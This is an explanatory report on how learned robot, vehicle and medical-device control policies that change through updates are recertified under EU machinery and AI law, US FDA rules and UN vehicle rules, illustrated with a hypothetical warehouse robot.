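# Recertifying machines whose control policies change after deployment

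## Why an approval is tied to one version of a machine's software

Robots, vehicles and medical devices can injure people, so most countries require some form of approval before a manufacturer may sell them. For a long time, approved machines changed only through wear and repairs. But when a machine's behaviour comes from a trained neural network, manufacturers now keep retraining the network after the sale and send out the new version wirelessly, as an over-the-air update. Recertification is the process of getting such a change accepted, which requires deciding whether the old approval still holds and, if not, what evidence would justify a new one.

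### What a control policy is

A control policy is the part of a machine's software that turns what the machine senses into what it does. In many robots today, the inputs are camera pictures, the current joint angles and an instruction in plain English, and the outputs are the next joint angles. One such policy is π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Garg, Xing and colleagues ran it on a two-armed laboratory robot in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026). The policy computes 50 future positions at a time, and the robot carries out 25 of them before the policy receives new pictures. At the speeds they used, the arms therefore move for half a second or more on old information.

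A neural network learns these movements through training instead of following hand-written rules. In one common method, people steer the robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera and joint readings and how the person moved the arm at each moment. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until that output is close to the recorded movement. Garg and colleagues needed only 30 demonstrations, totalling 2.2 minutes of steering, to get a pretrained policy to pick up red and green cubes in 65% of trials. The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which software scores the network's attempts, usually in simulation, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

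Hand-written control code is easier to review than a trained network. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, reports that a network of 10 million weights replaced 109,504 lines of C++ for whole-body control. Figure trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and with reinforcement learning in simulation. An engineer can read the C++, though slowly. She can find the line that limits the force at a joint, see which routines depend on it, and show a reviewer that her edit to the gripping routine left the code of the braking routine unchanged. Edits to ordinary code go wrong too, which is why programmers rerun old tests after each one, but a reviewer can find the code that performs a given function. In general, nobody can identify which of the network's 10 million weights control gripping.

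### Why a change aimed at one behaviour reaches others

The policy can be written as a function, a = f(o, w), where o is what the machine senses, w is the full set of weights and a is the action. Actions in every situation depend on the same w. Retraining changes w to reduce the error on the training examples. If those examples show only boxes, the error measures only how well the robot handles boxes, and nothing in the calculation preserves its ability to handle bottles. Engineers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

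Garg and colleagues measured in simulation how further training affects the tasks a policy can already perform. They started with a policy that averaged 90.8% success on ten tasks and trained it further on two new ones, stacking a red block on a green block and the reverse. The new version stacked with 93% success, so a tester who checked only the stacking would have passed it. But its average success rate on the ten old tasks fell to 16.6%. Six of them fell to zero, including handing over a microphone, which the earlier version had managed in every trial.

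That experiment used the crudest method, retraining on new data alone, so it probably overstates the forgetting a careful manufacturer would see. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained policies forget much less than small ones trained from scratch if engineers mix stored examples of the old tasks into the retraining data. Performance on the old tasks sometimes even improves. Garg and colleagues tried a related method, adding recordings of the old policy's own attempts to the training data. The ten-task average recovered to 70.6%, but the microphone handover recovered only to 62%.

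Mixing general data into the training does not always preserve a model's old abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot movements alone lowered one model's score on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether a model can tell which objects a picture contains, from 88.87% to 0.04%. A half-and-half mix with general questions about pictures failed to prevent the damage. A score that far below guessing may mean that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and the knowledge may still have been in its weights. This distinction makes little difference to a person standing next to a robot. The amount of damage depends on how the model is trained, and the manufacturer finds out by testing the old behaviours again.

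### Three approval systems

In the European Union an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone sells vehicles of that type, a procedure called type approval. (The US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA, similarly authorises many medical devices before sale.) On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. The approval took more than 18 months, over 3,000 hours of testing, over 1,000 test runs by the RDW itself, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It covered version 2026.3.6, and The Next Web (2026) noted that the day before the approval Elon Musk had been promoting a version 15 built on a model with ten times the parameters. Reuters' *Dutch regulator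 to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) reports that Tesla must check any significant software update with the authority beforehand.

Industrial machinery in the EU goes through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. For most machines, the manufacturer itself assesses the risks, assembles a technical file and signs a declaration. Some high-risk machinery must also be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated under EU law to do this. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and expressly covers software and AI functions. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, whose company Solid Sands sells test suites for compilers and so gains from more testing, says manufacturers used to qualify their software tools once, freeze them, certify the product and then avoid changes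 wherever possible. The declaration refers to the design in the technical file, so manufacturers that left the design unchanged didn't have to check whether the declaration was still true.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own road vehicles, and the regulator acts afterwards if a defect appears. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, contrasts this with the European system to explain why Dutch cars run different software from American ones. Because no US authority approves a software version in advance, the manufacturer has to judge whether each version is ready. *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a paper from the robotaxi operator Waymo, lists twelve acceptance criteria for this decision. Waymo says it repeats its original readiness analysis before it deploys safety-relevant software updates. Its decision still rests on how one version performed in tests up to a certain date.

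All three systems thus produce a judgement about one set of weights in one machine on one date. The machine matters as well as the weights. When Garg and colleagues pointed their simulated robot's head camera straight down without changing its weights, success on the ten tasks fell from 90.8% to 51.6%. With hand-written code, a manufacturer can carry some of the old evidence over to a new version by showing which routines stayed the same. After a full retraining, there are no unchanged routines to show, and the old test results are, strictly speaking, for a different function.

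### Who changes the policy, and how often

The most familiar kind of change is a new frozen version from the manufacturer. The company trains the network on its own computers, fixes the weights, tests the result and installs the same file on every machine of that model. Tesla, for example, released version 14.3.8 of FSD in North America on 27 August 2026, according to *特斯拉在北美推送2026.26.6.5大更新，整合FSD v14.3.8与夏季更新* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Version 14.3.13 followed on 24 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). That is five version numbers in 58 days, or one about every 12 days if Tesla skipped none. Because the release notes were unchanged, owners had no way of knowing what was different. Four weeks later Tesla released version 15, which it described as upgrading "every part of the end-to-end driving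 network", according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*.

Such releases often fix problems. In January 2026, US safety investigators said they were looking into Waymo cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. By mid-February, a software release had already addressed the problem, according to the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, though she said it was not a complete fix because each encounter with a bus is different (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

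A user or an integrator, the firm that fits a robot into a particular workplace, can also retrain the policy. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test programme in which customers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's models and run them on their own robots. Whoever approved the original robot never saw the retrained policy. The customer also usually lacks the original training data, which is normally used to keep a model from forgetting what it learned before.

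In-service learning, finally, changes the policy while the machine is in use, without a separate release by the manufacturer. It raises its own technical problems and is not sharply distinct from ordinary releases. *Learning while Deploying*, from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes a fleet whose robots upload records of their work, including failures and human interventions. A central program retrains the policy on these records and periodically sends the new version to the fleet. This is a rapid series of manufacturer releases if someone freezes and tests each new policy before it goes out, but it is in-service learning if the loop runs unattended and testers never have a fixed version to examine.

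### A warehouse robot and three updates

Suppose a warehouse robot has a wheeled base and one arm, both controlled by a learned policy. It drives along the aisles, picks goods off shelves and puts them into crates, while people work in the same aisles. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports that the Polish company Nomagic already uses a policy of this sort in live customer operations. By the company's own account, the policy roughly halved the rate at which its robots stall and need human help.

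The manufacturer of the imaginary robot has approval for version 1 and now wants to make three changes.

- Update A retrains the robot's object recognition, because the robot keeps missing goods in a new kind of packaging.
- Update B lets the arm move at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1.0.
- Update C lets each robot adjust its routes from its own experience.

A and B are new frozen versions, although A would count as retraining by the user if the warehouse operator did it with its own pictures. C is in-service learning. The amount of software that changes is a poor guide to the danger. Update A may shift millions of weights and leave the people in the aisle as safe as before, or it may disturb how the arm moves around obstacles, and nobody can tell which from the weights. Update B might change only one number, but it raises the arm's top speed by 50%. At that speed the arm has 2.25 times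 as much kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, and it travels 50% farther in the time the brakes take to respond. Update C changes little on the day of its release, but a month later a site with twenty robots may have twenty different policies.

Whether each of these needs a new approval is a legal question, and the tests differ from one body of law to another, but the practical dilemma is the same everywhere. If the manufacturer had to repeat the full assessment every time, a fix for cars that drive incorrectly around school buses would have to wait for review just as a smoother lane change would, and the faulty version would stay on the road in the meantime. The RDW's first review of Tesla's system took more than 18 months, and at the autumn's pace some 45 further versions would have come out in America in that time. Later reviews should go faster, since the first includes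 getting to know the system. In November 2026 the RDW approved a set of changes to the same system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. One of them cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), so even a change that makes the car slower went through the authority. Wider acceptance takes longer still. On 1 December the EU-wide vote on the system was yet to come, possibly on the 15th, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) put the RDW's bill for its review at €365,000, to which Tesla objected.

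Regulators have not settled the matter. In UN talks on vehicle rules in late 2026, Japan summarised the views of governments and industry on driving systems that use a single network to turn camera input into steering. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows these talks, lists training data and retraining among the summary's five topics. The common view was that the existing UN framework for automated driving generally applies to such systems, with amendments still under discussion.

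If nobody reassesses the machines, the warehouse robot's approval after update A rests on tests of weights that no robot still runs. After update B, the approval gives a speed that the arm exceeds. With update C, the robots start to differ from the approved version during the first shift, and the difference grows by a different amount in each robot. The manufacturer could not say what its machines now do without checking them.

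## Deciding whether a change needs a new approval

For each of its three updates, the warehouse robot's manufacturer has to decide whether the law requires a new approval. The answer depends mainly on how the update affects the robot's safety, so the manufacturer has to run some tests first.

The EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act both use the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a new conformity assessment, but they define it differently. Neither definition is in use yet. The Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). US medical device law and the UN's vehicle rules have their own tests.

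### The Machinery Regulation

The definition is in Article 3(16) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is physical or digital, so a software update can qualify.
2. It comes after the machine went on sale or into service.
3. The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
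4. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
5. It requires new protection, either guards or protective devices that cannot go in without altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A guard is a physical barrier such as a fence. A protective device might be a laser scanner that detects an approaching person, and the safety control system is the hardware and software that then stops the machine.

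Because of the second condition, the same file of weights can have a different legal status depending on when it is installed. Version 2 is a modification for robots already working in a warehouse, but a robot that leaves the factory next month with version 2 installed is a new product. The manufacturer must ensure that the new robot meets every safety requirement, whether or not the change from version 1 was substantial.

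The third condition is hard to apply because the definition gives no date by which the manufacturer must have foreseen the change. Recital 32 in the Regulation's preamble suggests the date of sale, since it says the original risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at that time. On this reading, an update first thought of two years after the sale is unforeseen, however carefully the manufacturer then plans it. This seems the better reading, because manufacturers plan all their own updates, and if later planning were enough, no manufacturer could ever substantially modify its own machine.

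The fifth condition narrows the definition most. Suppose a retrained policy swings the robot's arm closer to people's heads, and the existing scanner still stops the arm when someone enters its zone. Although the risk has risen, the update is not a substantial modification as the article is written, because nobody needs to add a guard.

The drafting history suggests that this was deliberate. Parltrack's *1 Amendments of Geoffroy DIDIER related to 2021/0105(COD)* preserves earlier wording, under which a change was substantial if compliance with the safety requirements "may be affected". The change to the arm would have been substantial under that wording, but the final text replaced it with the conditions on risk and new protection. The preamble is somewhat broader than the article, because recital 26 refers only to "new significant protective measures", and a lawyer could argue that a new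 speed limit in the software is such a measure. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, so it cannot remove one of the article's conditions.

This gives engineers an incentive to avoid adding safety devices. When an update makes the arm too dangerous, an engineer can often choose the remedy. Adding a second scanner and connecting it to the safety controller would make the update a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. She could avoid the assessment by training the policy to keep the arm farther from people, since that adds no new guard, although the scanner is easier to verify and probably protects people better.

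An update outside the definition can still be unlawful. Under Article 10(9), a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine it sold does not conform to the Regulation must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if the machine presents a risk. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), from the Dutch technology industry association FME, points out that employers also have duties towards their workers. But these duties don't require anyone to repeat the conformity assessment before releasing the update.

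Official guidance has not settled when a change needs a new approval. Under the old Machinery Directive, users were often unsure whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Germany's labour ministry (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales) issued guidance in its *Interpretationspapier zum Thema "Wesentliche Veränderung von Maschinen"* (2015), but that paper predates the new definition. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the new Regulation, and one of the drafting groups is working on substantial modification. By 11 November 2026, four chapters had appeared, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. IBF, which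 sells CE-marking software, expected the full guide by the end of the year.

Even when finished, the guide will be "purely supportive and non-binding", as the European Commission describes it in the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

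### The AI Act

The AI Act's test applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For AI in products, this generally means that the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and that EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A policy that only picks goods might not be high-risk if the robot relies entirely on a separate scanner to protect people.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Those requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Schnurr (2026) summarises the definition this way in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE in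 a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Schnurr calls the Machinery Regulation's definition similar to the AI Act's, but two differences matter to someone releasing an update. The AI Act ties "foreseen" to a particular assessment, so a provider (roughly what machinery law calls the manufacturer) can't later claim to have foreseen the change all along. The AI Act also has no condition about guards, so a retrained policy that recognises people less reliably could be a substantial modification even if it doesn't call for a new fence.

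It is less clear how much a change must affect compliance before the system needs a new assessment. The article covers changes that affect compliance, while *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, covers changes that "may affect" it. The recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. A provider that followed the recital would reassess more often. It is also unclear whether a drop in accuracy counts if accuracy stays above the level the provider declared.

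*Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk, states that a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer continues to use it. This rule remains in the text after the 2026 amendments to the Act.

Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. These changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered the changes.

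Neither Article 43(4) nor Recital 128 specifies how detailed this description must be. A provider might write only that its robot "adapts its routes to local traffic", or it might give the smallest permitted distance from a person, the highest speed in each aisle and the test that a robot must pass before it uses a new route. Schnurr argues that learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, but that seems hard to check if the description contains no limits.

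In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr proposes lists of changes that do and do not qualify, like those that already exist for software in EU medical devices. He also recommends the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements. Under that draft, an update is substantial if it introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The Commission has since released the final guidance (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

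### US medical devices and UN vehicle rules

Many medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use.

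Because the rule says "could", the manufacturer has to consider what might happen and cannot wait for evidence of harm. "Affect" includes improvement, so a new version that detects far more tumours has significantly affected effectiveness, and the FDA will want to see the evidence. The agency's 2017 guidance on software changes treats a new or altered risk control as a reason for a new submission if the hazard could cause significant harm. An update that required a larger stopping zone for a surgical robot would generally count, even if nobody had added a guard. A manufacturer that concludes it needs no new clearance keeps its reasons on file. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise a list of future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

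Under UN Regulation 156, a vehicle manufacturer must determine whether an update affects characteristics covered by a type approval, such as properties of the brakes, the steering or a driver-assistance system. The manufacturer must also identify any functions the update adds that the approved vehicle lacked. The EU and Japan apply this regulation, but the United States does not.

This test does not start with risk, which is why even Tesla's lower speed margin went through the Dutch authority. An update could also make a car worse at something no vehicle regulation measures without affecting its approval.

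| Regime | Which changes count | Effect of planning the change | What follows if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Those that add a hazard or raise a risk and also require certain new guards or devices, or measures for stability or strength | Exempt if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it | New conformity assessment by whoever made the change |
| EU AI Act | Those that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose | Exempt if the initial conformity assessment covered it; learning systems also need documentation | New conformity assessment |
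| US medical devices (510(k)) | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly change the intended use | Exempt only under a plan that the FDA has authorised | New submission to the FDA |
| UN Regulation 156 | Those that affect characteristics covered by a type approval | No general exemption | Return to the approval authority |

In all four systems, the manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change needs a new approval. If it wrongly decides that the change does not, an authority may find out only when it inspects the records or investigates an accident.

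### Three updates under the two EU tests

The AI Act's answers do not apply to the warehouse robot, because a 2026 amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must carry some of the Act's provisions over into machinery law, but Article 43 is not on the list reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The answers still matter for products that remain under the Act, such as a surgical robot that receives similar updates.

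We assume that the learned policy is high-risk, that none of the three updates was foreseen in the original assessment, and that a laser scanner on the robot's base stops the arm when a person enters a set zone.

For **update A**, the retrained object recognition, the manufacturer first has to check whether anything else has changed. If tests show that the arm moves as before and the robot recognises people as reliably as before, the update is not substantial under either law. If the robot now detects crouching people less often, but the scanner, which works separately, still stops the arm in time, the update is still not substantial under the Machinery Regulation because it requires no new guard. It probably is substantial under the AI Act, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. Schnurr gives retraining that shifts a system's accuracy between groups of people as an example of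 a change that could affect compliance.

**Update B**, the faster arm, clearly increases an existing risk, so whether it needs a new approval under the Machinery Regulation depends on the remedy. Suppose the scanner and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the arm then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At the old speed of 1.0 metres per second, the arm travels 30 centimetres before it stops, 20 before braking starts and 10 during braking. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 52.5 centimetres, 30 before braking and 22.5 during. The stopping zone therefore has to grow by at least 22.5 centimetres, and by more once the manufacturer allows for how far a person walks while the arm is stopping.

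If the scanner can cover the larger zone, the manufacturer only changes a setting. This alters the safety control system but adds no guard or device, so the update seems to fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. If the scanner's range is too short, the manufacturer has to connect a second scanner to the safety controller, which makes the update a substantial modification. The update is also a substantial modification if the faster arm could tip the robot over when it brakes and the base needs a counterweight, because a counterweight is a stability measure. Installing the same file can therefore be a substantial modification on one robot but not on another with a longer-range scanner.

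Under the AI Act, the scanner's range does not determine whether the update is substantial. The provider assessed the risks at 1.0 metres per second and the robot now exceeds that speed, so its compliance with the risk management requirements is at least in doubt. A cautious provider would treat the update as substantial.

**Update C**, the route learning, involves two changes, installing the learning function and everything the robots learn afterwards. The installation is an unforeseen digital change to machines already sold. If the robots' new routes bring them closer to people but the scanner still protects everyone, the installation is not substantial under the Machinery Regulation. It probably is substantial under the AI Act, and the exemption for learning systems does not apply because the provider did not specify anything about learning at the initial assessment. Once the provider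 sets limits on the learning in a new assessment, later changes within those limits should be exempt.

The two laws differ most clearly on A and C, where the behaviour changes but the hardware stays the same. Most updates to a learned policy are likely to be of this kind.

### When medical devices and vehicles come under the EU tests

The AI Act's test applies to a medical device with learned software if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if EU device law requires a notified body to assess the device. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation kept medical devices among the products to which the Act applies directly. A device can also count as a machine under the Machinery Regulation if it has powered moving parts joined for a specific use. But under Article 9, that Regulation does not apply to risks that more specific EU law covers, so the machinery test would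 matter only for risks that device law does not cover.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars and lorries that fall under EU type-approval law, but it does cover machinery mounted on them. If a lorry carries a loading arm with a learned control policy, the machinery test applies to an update to the arm, and the vehicle rules apply to an update to the steering. The regulation also covers vehicles not subject to type approval, such as e-scooters, except for risks from traffic on public roads. Vehicle type-approval law is also one of the laws whose products are mostly exempt from the AI Act's direct requirements.

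If the manufacturer sold its robot in the United States for handing instruments to surgeons, that intended use could make the robot a medical device, and the FDA's test would then apply to all three updates. Regulation 156 would apply only if the robot became a road vehicle with a type approval.

### When someone other than the manufacturer makes the change

Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, anyone who carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. If the warehouse operator hires an integrator to retrain the policy and fit a longer arm that requires a second scanner, the integrator must assess the modified robot, compile the technical documentation and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot conforms. If the robot is part of a larger assembly, these duties cover only the machines that the change affects. The exemption for people who modify their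 own machines for private use does not cover a warehouse company.

Importers and distributors face a stricter rule. Under Article 17, they take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in such a way that its compliance "might be affected", even if the change requires no new guard. So the operator does not become the manufacturer if it retrains the robot with its own pictures (update A) and no new guard is necessary, but a distributor that does the same retraining before reselling the robot might.

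Similarly, under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, or any third party, becomes its provider by substantially modifying it, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. Changing the system's purpose can have the same effect. Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and then uses it to assess existing employees for promotion.

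A customer that takes on duties this way may be unable to perform them, because it usually lacks the manufacturer's training data and test results. Before retraining a policy, it should either have a contract that requires the manufacturer to supply the documents it would need, or make only changes that the manufacturer has already assessed.

The manufacturer has some control over who is responsible for a change. If its original assessment covers retraining by customers within stated limits, retraining within those limits is a foreseen change, and the manufacturer remains responsible. If the assessment leaves retraining out, the customer may have to do the new assessment. Schnurr therefore calls the scope of the original assessment a strategic choice.

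When a robot learns in service, it changes its own routes, and nobody at the warehouse carries out a modification. Article 18 covers only modifications carried out by a person. On the most natural reading, the manufacturer that built in the learning remains responsible, because under recital 32 the original risk assessment should include risks from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

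### Common mistakes

None of the four tests measures how much code a change alters, though programmers may be tempted to judge by that. Schnurr describes a company that changes the scoring weights in its recruitment software through the vendor's settings page, which can alter the system's risks even though no code or training data has changed. He also describes a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimate. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse, even though its own code is unchanged, because it receives scores outside the range its maker tested. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so reviewing each on its own could miss the problem.

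Another mistake is to split a large change into small ones. The manufacturer could raise the arm's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second in five updates of 0.1. The last update adds only 15% to the arm's kinetic energy, so a reviewer comparing it with the previous version might let it pass. But the energy is now more than double that of the version originally assessed. That version is the right baseline under the AI Act, whose definition refers to the initial conformity assessment. The FDA likewise tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it most recently cleared and to consider the changes together. The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify a baseline, but its definition would be easy to evade if each small update reset the comparison.

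A manufacturer can also describe its planned changes so broadly that every update appears to be planned. It has a reason to do so under both EU definitions, which exempt foreseen changes. Suppose the technical file for version 1 states that "the manufacturer may improve the control policy from time to time". Updates A, B and C would all fit. But nobody could have assessed the risks of an unspecified improvement, and Recital 128 exempts changes to learning systems only if they have been assessed. A more useful entry would state that the arm's speed may rise to 1.5 metres per second if the scanner's zone grows to a specified size and the robot passes a specified stopping test. The manufacturer could then test the fastest permitted version before selling the first robot.

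## Getting changes approved in advance: predetermined change control plans

A company that sells medical devices in the United States can ask the FDA to approve changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes and the tests that each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can later make a listed change without a new submission, provided the changed device passes its tests. The FDA reviews the tests in advance but normally sees no results before the update reaches patients, so the protection depends on how good the plan's tests are.

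### How the plans became law

The FDA has tried two ways of handling frequent software changes. The first, a software precertification pilot launched in 2017, assessed the developer instead of each product. Developers that demonstrated organisational excellence would get faster reviews, as Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025). The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 after concluding that it would need new legal powers from Congress to run such a scheme.

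The other way was to approve the changes themselves in advance. The FDA proposed this in an April 2019 discussion paper and accepted some plans before any statute mentioned them, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. On 29 December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer now needs no new submission for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device on which its clearance relied.

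Section 515C also requires rivals that seek clearance by comparing their product with a device that has a plan to use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A rival can't rely on an updated version that the FDA has never examined, but it also needs to match only the older, possibly weaker version.

The details are in non-binding FDA guidance. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to its *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*. The current version (FDA, 2025) keeps the same three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. It applies to devices with AI. A separate draft from August 2024 extends the idea to devices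 without AI, as the law firm King & Spalding (2024) notes.

### Which changes a plan can cover

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on new data of the same kind, adding inputs such as the patient's age, and making the device work with new compatible equipment. A manufacturer can also plan to improve the device for a group of patients already covered by its approved use.

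A change that gives the device a new purpose does not qualify. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, the manufacturer of a program that analyses skin lesions for doctors may extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but may not switch to a thermal camera or offer the program directly to patients, because the plan covers neither.

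Changes too minor to require a new submission don't belong in a plan. At the other extreme, the FDA considers some changes unsuitable for a plan on any device. It judges the rest case by case and urges makers of life-sustaining and other high-risk devices to discuss a proposed plan with the agency before filing it.

The manufacturer must also state whether each change is manual or automatic. A manual change needs a person to act, review or decide at some step. In an automatic change, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, the software changes itself. The agency will consider plans with automatic changes, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests limits on how far the software may change itself. China is stricter. Developers there must lock a self-learning algorithm once the device is on the market and get approval before it can update, according to Zhang and colleagues.

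A change can be global (the same on every device) or local (different for a particular hospital or patient). For a local change, the FDA wants to know which local conditions justify it. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, adds that some countries may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient. It also advises manufacturers to consider how local and global changes interact. If fifty hospitals each have their own version, the manufacturer must either test a global update on all fifty versions or erase the local adaptations.

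If the FDA regulated the version of the warehouse robot that hands instruments to surgeons, the three updates might appear in its plan as follows.

| Planned change | Limits in the plan | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| A: retrain the recognition of instruments for new packaging (manual, global) | Same cameras and same types of instrument | Recognises the new packaging at a stated rate, loses no more than a stated amount on the old, and moves the arm as safely as before |
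| B: raise the arm's top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second (manual, global) | No speed above 1.5, and a larger stopping zone | Stops in time at full speed with the heaviest instrument |
| C: let each robot adjust its movements from experience (automatic, local) | Fixed limits on speed and on distance from people | An automatic test of every new version, with a return to the previous one if it fails |

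Update A fits the guidance best. Update B might qualify because engineers can measure a stopping distance, though the FDA could decide that the added risk is too great for a plan. Update C is the hardest to get authorised because the manufacturer must show in advance that an automatic test would catch a dangerous version without human supervision.

### What the modification protocol contains

The second part of the plan, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into four components and recommends a table that links every change to the methods used for it.

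**Data management** covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from developers. In the FDA's terms, training data set the model's weights, tuning data help developers choose between candidate models, and test data are used to evaluate the finished model. Test data should generally come from different sites than the other two. For the surgical robot, they would come from operating theatres where nobody had recorded training examples. Otherwise the policy might pass because it had learned the layout of particular rooms.

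**Retraining practices** specify which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured decline in performance. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep other functions from being affected. For a control policy, the answer has to include tests of the old behaviours, because the policy in the block-stacking experiment forgot so much.

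**Performance evaluation** fixes the measurements, pass marks and statistical tests in advance. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, since a series of small losses could otherwise go unnoticed. A common pass mark is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old one. In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity, the share of real cases the software detects, within such a margin of the original. When software drives hardware, the manufacturer should also test the hardware's behaviour.

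**Update procedures** cover installation, notice to users and monitoring afterwards. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will check critical features such as alarms after an update, how it will detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients, and whether it can restore the previous version. The device's labelling should tell users that a plan exists but describe only the changes already made.

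### Assessing changes together

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol's tests control those risks. For each change, the manufacturer compares a device with only that change to the unmodified device. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

The combined assessment can reveal a danger that the separate ones miss. Suppose update A makes the surgical robot 0.1 seconds slower to recognise a surgeon's hand, and update B raises the arm's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. The delay lets the arm travel an extra 10 centimetres at the old speed and an extra 15 at the new one. Each update might pass when tested alone, but a robot with both might still hit the surgeon's hand.

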